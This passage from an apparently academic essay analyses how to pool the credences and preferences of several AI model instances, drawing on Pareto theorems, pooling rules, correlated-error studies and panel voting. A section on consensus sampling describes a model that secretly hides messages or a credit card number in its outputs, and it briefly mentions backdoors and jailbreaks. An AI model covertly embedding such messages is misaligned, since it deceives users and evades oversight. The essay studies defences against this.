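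A simpler approach is to ask the instance for a lower and an upper probability, but the resulting interval may not correspond to anything in the model. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that a model's statement about its uncertainty may report an estimate from a separate method or one the model produces as it answers. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* suggests that we can read an imprecise forecast, even from one forecaster, as a joint report by several precise forecasters. Anyone who acts on the forecast should then respect the rankings on which all the precise forecasters agree. This explains how to use an interval, but not whether the instance's own choices follow it.

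We could also look at when an instance declines to rank two options, which Kurata and Nakamura treat as informative. But an instance may decline because its training discourages the topic, or because its instructions require it to be at least 80 percent sure before answering. Under that instruction, an instance with a precise credence of 0.7 would also abstain.

One could test whether an instance's stated probability interval matches its choices, including when it declines to choose. An instance that puts H at 0.4 to 0.6 should prefer a ticket that pays 1 if H is true, and nothing otherwise, over a sure 0.3. It should prefer a sure 0.7 over the ticket, and decline to rank the ticket against a sure 0.45 or 0.55. If it did this reliably across wordings and sampling temperatures, it would have the preferences that the theorems about imprecise credences assume. If it behaved as though it had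 a single probability for H, the theorems about agents with precise credences would apply instead.

### One goal or several users

If all the instances value every outcome identically, any choice that matters to one matters to all. The theorems showing that the group's beliefs must lie within the intersection, that one member must be a dictator, or that the unrestricted Pareto* principle fails don't apply to such instances, because they all assume diverse tastes, with some choices that matter to only one member.

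The common-taste theorem of Danan and colleagues still applies. Every act is a common-taste act here, so a group can satisfy even the full Pareto principle by keeping its beliefs within the convex hull. If one instance gives H a probability of 0.6 to 0.8 and another gives it 0.7 to 0.9, the group may use any beliefs from 0.6 to 0.9. If the group also accepts the Pareto* principle, its beliefs must include the whole range from 0.7 to 0.8. The group never has to exclude an instance because of its opinions.

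Instances that share weights, the numbers a model learns in training, don't necessarily share a goal. *How to Count AIs* (2026) notes that copying an AI agent can mean copying only its weights, or also its system prompt (its standing instructions), or the whole conversation so far. It also warns that two instances can behave similarly while pursuing different goals. Even identical instructions can produce different preferences. For example, instances instructed to "save your user money" favor different outcomes if they have different users.

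The impossibility results then apply again. Suppose one instance negotiates for a buyer and another for a seller. They consider a clause under which the seller pays the buyer 10 if a shipment is late, and the buyer pays the seller 10 if it is on time. Drafting the clause costs each side 1. The buyer's instance puts the chance of a late shipment, p, at 60 to 80 percent, and the seller's puts it at 20 to 40 percent.

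| | If the shipment is late | If it is on time | Expected change | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | +9 | −11 | 20p − 11 | 1 to 5 |
| Seller | −11 | +9 | 9 − 20p | 1 to 5 |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Both instances prefer the clause under every probability they find plausible, but a coordinator that weights the two users equally has to reject it under any belief. Other positive weights don't help in general, because the ranges don't overlap. To satisfy the full Pareto principle, the coordinator would have to ignore one user.

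If the ranges overlapped, the coordinator could use the intersection. But if the instances found some priors more plausible than others, Nakamura's theorem would require them to share a most plausible prior, and instances that have read different documents may well not share one. Even if the instances have identical credal sets, as instances of one model easily might, the Pareto* principle forces the coordinator to ignore all but one user's interests unless the shared belief is precise. The ordinary Pareto principle causes similar trouble if the instances rank their options by maxmin or Hurwicz.

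Even if training gives all the instances similar values, the problem can remain. As Danan and colleagues note, tastes are diverse whenever the members' utility functions are linearly independent, meaning that no function is a weighted sum of the others, apart from a constant. Suppose each instance gives its own user's gains a weight of 0.6 and the other user's a weight of 0.4. An outcome in which the buyer gains 3 and the seller loses 2 is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1 to the buyer's instance and 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 2 = 0 to the seller's. Only the buyer's instance cares about this outcome, so the two instances' tastes are still diverse.

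Similar values make conflicts less common. With these weights, the clause is worth 4p − 3 to the buyer's instance, and this value runs from −0.6 to 0.2 over the instance's range for p. By symmetry, the clause's value to the seller's instance has the same range. Neither instance can now rank the clause against having no clause, so the Pareto principle no longer requires the coordinator to accept it. The theorems show whether such conflicts are possible but not how often they arise, and in practice the frequency may matter more.

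### Shared weights and separate contexts

Two instances with the same weights and context assign the same probabilities to any possible next text, apart from small numerical differences between machines. If instances of one model give different opinions, the cause is either different contexts or random sampling. This looks like the setting of Aumann's agreement theorem, with shared weights as the common prior and separate contexts as private evidence.

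The resemblance is imperfect because a context also contains instructions and the instance's own earlier reasoning, which is affected by random draws. An early mistake can stay in the context and influence later answers even though it isn't evidence. The instance may also fail to conditionalize on what it reads. Still, instances that disagree because they have read different things should exchange their evidence instead of merging their credences. This is often easier for them than for people, since they can pass on documents word for word.

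Suppose two instances start with even odds on a hypothesis H. Documents a, b and c each favor H by 4 to 1, independently given whether H is true. One instance reads a and b, and the other reads b and c. Each multiplies the odds by four twice and reports odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.941. Someone who had read all three would have odds of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or a probability of 0.985.

Since the two reports are identical, the hull, the intersection and every average of them stay at 0.941. As with the two engineers and their pump, starting from imprecise priors wouldn't bring the correct answer within the hull. The Upco rule multiplies the reported odds and gets 256 to 1, because it counts document b twice. To correct this, the group has to divide by the odds that someone would have after reading only b:

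(16 × 16) / 4 = 64.

The reports alone don't show whether the correction is needed. Both instances report 0.941 in every row of this table, where d is a fourth document of the same kind:

| One instance reads | The other reads | Correct combined odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | a and b | 16 to 1 | 0.941 |
| a and b | b and c | 64 to 1 | 0.985 |
| a and b | c and d | 256 to 1 | 0.996 |

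These small differences in probability can change a decision. Suppose the instances have the same tastes, and an act is worth 1 if H is true and −40 if it isn't. At their reported odds of 16 to 1, the act is worth about −1.4, so both instances reject it, and even the common-taste Pareto principle requires the group to reject it too. But at the correct odds of 64 to 1, it is worth about +0.37. If the possible loss is 100 instead of 40, the act is worth −0.55 at the correct odds, but a group that multiplied the reported odds would value it at +0.61 and wrongly accept it.

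The instances may not need to exchange the documents. They could find the overlap by comparing lists of what they have read, and either could say how strongly b favors H. If they exchange the full text, though, they might also discover that a and c repeat the same press release, in which case 64 to 1 is too high. Sometimes confidentiality between users will prevent any exchange. If the group knows only that each instance read two documents of this kind, it can narrow the odds to between 16 to 1 and 256 to 1.

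Averaging makes more sense when instances have read the same documents and their credences differ only because of random sampling in their reasoning. They then have no evidence to exchange, and averaging reduces the noise from sampling.

### What happens when someone copies an instance

Theorems about groups usually take the list of members as given, but anyone with enough computing power can add instances to a group. *How to Count AIs* asks whether seventeen instances of Anthropic's AI model Claude are one agent or seventeen, and proposes counting coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. This suggests that exact copies should have no more influence together than the original had alone.

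Many rules fail this test. Suppose one instance assigns H a credence of 0.2 and another assigns it 0.8, and someone then copies the first instance until there are nine of it.

| Rule | One of each | Nine at 0.2, one at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | 0.5 | 0.26 |
| Equal-weight geometric rule | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Upco | 0.5 | about 0.00002 |
| Convex hull | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Intersection | empty | empty |

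Copying an instance distorts the result most under Upco, which treats each copy's report as new evidence. It doesn't change the hull or the intersection, because a copy adds no new probability functions and excludes none. It doesn't change the result of the unanimity rule either, since a copy vetoes only what the original already vetoed. But if a coordinator adds up the instances' utilities with equal weights, a user who runs nine instances counts nine times as much as a user who runs one, so users could gain influence by paying for more copies.

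A weighted rule can avoid this by dividing the original's weight among the copies. In the example, nine copies weighted 1/18 each have the same effect on either kind of average as one instance weighted 1/2. The group then has to know which instances are copies, and a copy is no longer exact once it reads something new.

The hull and the intersection are also less reliable than the table suggests, because a repeated report can change them unless it is an exact copy. Suppose someone runs an instance three times on the same documents and, because of random sampling, it reports 55 to 75 percent, 60 to 80 percent and 65 to 85 percent. The hull is 55 to 85 percent and the intersection is 65 to 75 percent, although all three runs rest on the same evidence. Further runs can widen the hull and eventually leave the intersection empty. Manchingal and colleagues observe a similar effect in their system,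 where adding a version of the model can widen the probability bounds but never narrow them. It therefore seems better to average repeated runs on one context before combining results from different contexts.

Copying also makes it easier to exploit the hull's sensitivity to extreme members, because someone can change a copy's instructions until it reports 0.01.

### Subagents inside a single network

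The closest formal work studies parts of one model rather than several instances of it. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) treats a network's components as agents, treats the network as averaging their probabilities, and proves an impossibility theorem about such averages. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) ask when subagents within a network would all benefit from combining.

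Each subagent i in their model has a probability function P_i over outcomes, such as the next word. Its utility for an outcome o is log P_i(o), because training rewards a language model for giving high log-probability to the text it sees. The group combines the members' probabilities into a function P, usually by the geometric rule. A member's *welfare gap* is then

Δ_i = E_P[log P_i] − E_{P_i}[log P_i],

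which is how much its expected utility changes when outcomes follow P instead of P_i. A member gains when the group gives more probability to outcomes that the member already considered likely.

With two outcomes, two members with different beliefs can't both gain from the geometric rule, and if one gains, the other loses. If a member gives an outcome probability x_i and the group gives it x, the welfare gap is

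(x − x_i) × log(x_i / (1 − x_i)).

For example, two equally weighted members with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 get a group probability of about 0.79. In natural logarithms, the member at 0.6 gains about 0.08 and the member at 0.9 loses about 0.25.

With three or more outcomes, every member can gain. Suppose one member gives three outcomes probabilities of 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01, and the other gives them 0.89, 0.01 and 0.10. The geometric rule with equal weights gives about 0.934, 0.033 and 0.033, and each member gains about 0.04. A linear average gives 0.89, 0.055 and 0.055, and each loses about 0.10. Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling can never make one member better off without making another worse off, because an average of different probability functions is more spread out than those functions typically are. For some groups, the geometric rule can't make every member better off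 either, whatever the weights.

Lee and colleagues also prove that copying a subagent changes neither the group's probabilities nor anyone's welfare gap, if the copies split the original's weight. Near-copies have less to gain from combining. If we split a fixed group probability function into members whose beliefs differ only slightly from it, they can't all strictly benefit. Instances of one model with similar contexts would often be near-copies in this sense.

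The result about copying also applies to instances that pool by the geometric rule, but the welfare measure doesn't suit them. In the example with overlapping documents, both instances report 0.941, so a group that also reports 0.941 has a welfare gap of zero for each instance. Each gap is about 0.12 if the group reports the correct probability of 0.985, and about 0.15 if it counts document b twice and reports 0.996. The group that double-counts therefore scores highest, because the measure increases with confidence in what the members already believe.

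The framework also derives each member's utilities from its beliefs. In the Pareto theorems, utilities and beliefs can vary independently, as they do when instances with the same beliefs serve different users. Lee and colleagues don't claim that their subagents correspond to identifiable parts of a real model, whereas a developer can list the running instances.

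## What has been measured in groups of AI models

Agreement among nine exact copies of an instance is no better evidence than the original's opinion. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that nine models from different companies are not like nine independent experts either, because different models often make the same mistakes.

### Different models, similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. It used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions. On average, the wrong answers matched 60 percent of the time on the first leaderboard and 42 percent on the second, compared with 33 and 13 percent if models had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the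 same company matched more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Random choice is a low bar, since a tempting wrong answer can also fool people who have never met. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked at how similarity changes with ability. Their measure is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

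where chance agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracy would show. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. In a separate test, models acting as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues allowed for accuracy. A group that lets one model coordinate the rest may therefore favor the members that resemble the coordinator.

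Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel is worth. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their number of effective votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ).

The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges amounted to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Their majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge. All nine agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1 percent of them, whereas Kohli calculates that independent judges would have been wrong on roughly 0.02 percent. Using only the best judge from each family didn't help and reduced the panel to 1.93 effective votes.

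The correct answer in this test was whatever most of 100 human annotators chose. Some of the sentences are ambiguous, so some "errors" may be reasonable readings that most annotators didn't share. The judges included older models such as GPT-4o, and the figures may differ for current ones. But the number of effective votes was also about 2 in a test where judges picked the better of two responses.

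Adding more judges would hardly help. With the same correlation, the formula gives at most 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes, however large the panel. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a related result, that a panel's chance of error may never fall to zero no matter how many equally correlated models are added.

A majority vote can also be wrong when one of the models has the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, less than the best model's 90.5 percent. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

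Some low estimates of independence can mislead because they count agreement on correct answers as dependence. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) concludes that five models' verdicts were worth about 1.6 independent ones, but it calculates this from how much the verdicts vary together. By that measure, five perfect models would count as a single vote because they would always agree. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that committees of different models had a low enough error correlation for majority voting to work in practice.

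### Repeated runs of one model

A group of instances is more like several runs of one model than a panel of different models. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes a system for a mathematics competition that takes a majority vote among several attempts by one model. By the formula above, an error correlation of 0.3 would make eight attempts worth only 2.6 independent ones. Using a more capable model improved the results. Prompting the model to use a different strategy in each attempt, such as working backward or trying small cases first, didn't improve them, although it might be expected to lower the correlation.

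In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 requests with no single right answer, such as writing a metaphor about time. They collected 50 responses to each request from every model and scored how similar the responses were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Responses from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

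Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request get high similarity scores even when they express different ideas. In their tests, 20 to 32 percent of such pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so the objection explains only part of the effect. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made the responses more varied. That is encouraging for creative work, but the mathematics attempts show that varied approaches don't guarantee independent errors.

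### Why agreement can mislead

To see how shared mistakes affect unanimity, suppose every member of a panel has the same misconception about 10 percent of yes-or-no questions and always gets those wrong. On the rest, each member is right 90 percent of the time, independently of the others.

| Members | Questions on which all agree | Correct when all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 percent | 81 percent |
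| 2 | 84 percent | 87 percent |
| 5 | 63 percent | 84 percent |
| 9 | 45 percent | 78 percent |

A unanimous verdict from nine members is less reliable here than one member's answer. As the panel grows, someone is more likely to get an ordinary question wrong and break the agreement, while the members always agree when they share a misconception. Unanimity is more reliable in real panels. Kohli's judges were right 90.9 percent of the time when they all agreed and 63.1 percent of the time when they didn't.

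Shared mistakes also make the convex hull of the members' beliefs too narrow. Suppose nine models each put the probability that their joint verdict is correct between 0.95 and 0.99, but such verdicts are correct only 91 percent of the time. The hull then excludes the right figure. If the models have the same tastes, all of them would pay 0.93 for a ticket worth 1 if the verdict is correct, and even the common-taste Pareto principle requires the group to buy it at that price, although the ticket is worth only 0.91 on the panel's record.

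### Are the stated probabilities usable?

Most of these studies record which answer a model gives, but pooling rules need probabilities. Goel and colleagues point out that models that give an option probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 may answer differently although they almost agree, while models at 0.51 and 0.99 answer alike. Kohli's results hardly changed when the prompt was reworded or listed the labels in reverse order. But the judges gave one-word verdicts, so we can't tell whether the probabilities behind them were stable.

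A model's stated probabilities should also be *coherent*, which means that at least one probability function fits all of them. For example, an instance that gives hypothesis H a range of 0.6 to 0.8 should say 0.2 to 0.4 when asked separately how likely H is to be false.

If the instance gives 0.3 to 0.5 for not-H instead, that implies a range of 0.5 to 0.7 for H. The two answers don't match, but probabilities from 0.6 to 0.7 fit both, and the group could use that range. If it gives 0.5 to 0.6 for not-H, no probability fits both answers. An instance that acted on them would pay 0.6 for a ticket on H and 0.5 for a ticket against it, and lose 0.1 whether or not H was true. It has no credal set to pool, so the group would have to question it further or leave it out.

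Coherence is a weak requirement, since an instance that says "0 to 1" about everything meets it. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026) mentions that other researchers recently adapted a measure of a credal set's width to the uncertainty that language models express in words. Such a measure can show how imprecise an instance's stated credences are. To judge whether these ranges are any good, we would need to compare them with how often the events happen.

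### Credal sets from several networks

Machine-learning researchers can build credal sets without asking a model for a range, as Manchingal and colleagues did with several versions of one language model. A *credal ensemble* uses the same method, the convex hull, for any group of neural networks. For example, three networks might assess a patient like this:

| | Diagnosis A | Diagnosis B | Diagnosis C |
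|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Second network | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Third network | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Range | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.3 |

*Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (González-García, Chau and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the networks' lack of knowledge contributes to the uncertainty. The measure is half the distance between the two most distant probability functions in the set. If distance means the largest difference in the probability given to any event, the second and third networks are furthest apart, at 0.3, and the result is 0.15. On standard benchmarks, the paper's measures performed about as well as existing ones and needed little computation. But if all three networks had learned the same mistake and gave the same probabilities, the result would be 0, and the system would treat them as fully informed.

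Chau and colleagues study a method that can correct for this using a classifier's past errors. The classifier first labels a set of test cases whose answers are known. For a new case, each possible label gets a score, roughly the share of test cases in which the true label fit the classifier's prediction no better than this label fits its prediction for the new case. The highest score is then raised to 1. The credal set contains every probability function that gives each set of labels a probability no higher than the highest score in that set. If labels A, B and C score 1, 0.3 and 0.05, every function in the credal set gives A at least 0.7 and C at most 0.05. If the classifier was often confidently wrong on the test cases, labels it rates as unlikely get higher scores, which makes the credal set wider.

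The method assumes that new cases resemble the test cases. In experiments on when to abstain and on detecting unfamiliar data, summaries of the credal sets often ranked cases better than a simple count of the labels above a threshold. They beat ordinary summaries of the classifier's probabilities on some tasks but not others. Chau and colleagues also prove that some common versions for predicting quantities, rather than labels, give every input the same credal set, so the set can't distinguish easy cases from hard ones.

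A panel can also abstain whenever its members disagree. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tried this with four models from different families. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the panel agreed on 85 percent of the questions and was right on 99.5 percent of those. But unanimous answers were right only 77 percent of the time on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and 70 percent on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects. *LLMs as a Jury* attributes the lower accuracy to errors the models share. Both tests are also multiple-choice, so there are fewer wrong answers to choose from, and two mistaken models are more likely to pick the same one.

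### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, apply a similar idea to text and images, where two models will hardly ever produce exactly the same output. They want to protect users from a model that secretly misbehaves, for example by hiding a message in an ordinary-looking picture. The user chooses a number s of models to rely on, out of k in total, and a maximum number of rounds R. In each round, the algorithm

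1. picks one of the k models at random and draws an output from it,
2. finds the probability that each of the k models gives that output,
3. divides the average of the s smallest probabilities by the average of all k, and
4. returns the output with a probability equal to that ratio.

If it has returned nothing after R rounds, it abstains. Suppose there are three models, s is 2, and the third model is the one that hides messages:

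| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0 | 67 percent |
| Picture with a hidden message | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.03 percent |

The third model can't block the ordinary picture by giving it a probability of zero, and it can't force its own picture through.

Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models. This holds for any definition of "unsafe" and doesn't require knowing which models are safest. In the example, with four rounds, the chance of returning the picture with the message is at most 4 × 0.0001 = 0.0004. The bound is low only when the s safest models rarely produce unsafe outputs. If two of the three models produced unsafe outputs 90 percent of the time and the third never did, the average for the safest two would be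 0.45, and four rounds would give a bound above 1.

A second result, which requires more than half of the models to be safe and to overlap, limits how often the algorithm abstains. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of their two probabilities. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9 to the power R, or about 35 percent after ten rounds. Independently trained models may hardly overlap on long texts, and the algorithm could then abstain almost every time.

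When s equals k, the algorithm draws from the equal-weight average of the models and never abstains. When s is 1, it uses the smallest probability that any model gives an output, which is the output's lower probability over the convex hull. A smaller s makes the algorithm more cautious and more likely to abstain, much as the unanimity rule leaves a group undecided.

Similar models overlap more, so the algorithm answers more often, but they are also more likely to share a fault. Kalai and colleagues expect their method to work better against a backdoor planted in one model than against *jailbreaks*, prompts that get around a model's safety training, because the same jailbreak often works on many models.

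In an image test of consensus sampling, one of three sources hid a credit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would give a picture with a number a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned no such pictures in 30 trials. It abstained in 37 percent of trials when allowed one round and in no trials when allowed four. The test was easy because the two safe sources were the same image model, so they overlapped completely.

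*Defense via Consensus* (2026) tests a related method on language models, meant to stop one model from passing a hidden preference, such as a favorite animal, to another that trains on its text. At each step, the method allows only continuations that both of two reference models might produce, and abstains if there are none. With one model, K2.6, it abstained during or just after the animal's name, which is where it should, because the two lists of likely continuations had nothing in common there. But the provider had already removed the unlikely continuations from both lists, so the overlap may have looked smaller than it was.

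### Discussion between models

Voting and sampling don't change each model's opinion. If the models discuss the question first, they could exchange evidence and correct each other, or give in to the majority. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) studied panels of models that answer medical questions over several rounds until they agree. The panels sometimes agreed on a wrong answer. They kept most of these wrong answers when faced with counter-evidence, changing 14.0 to 26.5 percent of them, compared with 3.3 to 5.5 percent of the correct ones.

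This difference can help a panel decide when to abstain, but only modestly. Suppose 85 percent of a panel's agreed answers are correct, and a challenge changes 5 percent of the correct ones and 20 percent of the wrong ones. About 87 percent of the unchanged answers are then correct, only slightly more than before. Of the answers that change, 59 percent were originally correct. *Unanimously Wrong* therefore uses how an agreement formed to decide when the panel should withhold its answer, rather than treating every changed answer as a correction.

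*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) offers some evidence that examining models' reasons helps more than counting their conclusions when a shared bias pushes many of them toward the same wrong answer. Producing more reasoning isn't enough, though. When Kohli asked each judge to reason step by step before answering, their errors became more alike and the panel's effective number of votes fell to 1.94. The judges worked separately, so conformity can't explain the result.

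An experiment could use the overlapping documents from the previous section to distinguish conformity from an exchange of evidence. Instances that only defer to each other will stay at 0.941, while instances that exchange what they read should reach 0.985, or 0.996 if they count the shared document twice. Scoring only whether answers are correct would not reveal the difference.

### How to measure Pareto violations

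The studies above mostly measure accuracy or how similar the models' answers are. They don't count Pareto violations, in which every member prefers one option and the group chooses another. To count them, an experimenter could give several instances documents about an uncertain event and tell each one what every outcome is worth to its user. Each instance would then privately state a probability range and choose between pairs of options, with the questions asked in several wordings. The experimenter would keep only the instances whose choices fit their stated ranges.

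The group would next choose between the same options. If one instance gives H a range of 0.6 to 0.8 and another gives it 0.7 to 0.9, both should prefer a ticket that pays 1 if H is true over a guaranteed 0.5, and a group that takes the 0.5 has violated the principle. A majority vote on each pair can't violate it, so the test would be more informative for groups that leave the decision to a coordinating model, or that average probabilities and payoffs separately.

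Random sampling would produce some violations by itself. If a single instance reverses its own clear preferences in 4 percent of runs, a rate of 5 percent for the group means little. The experimenter would also need to vary the evidence and the payoffs separately:

| Documents | Payoffs | What a violation above the noise rate would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | The group is ignoring a preference that it has no clear reason to overrule |
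| Different | Same | The group may have combined its evidence, which the experimenter can check against the correct probability |
| Same or different | Different | The group may be trading one user's losses against another's gains, as with the buyer and the seller |

The same experiment could test the Pareto* principle if both the instances and the group were allowed to answer "no preference". The experimenter would look for pairs in which no instance weakly prefers the first option but the group does.
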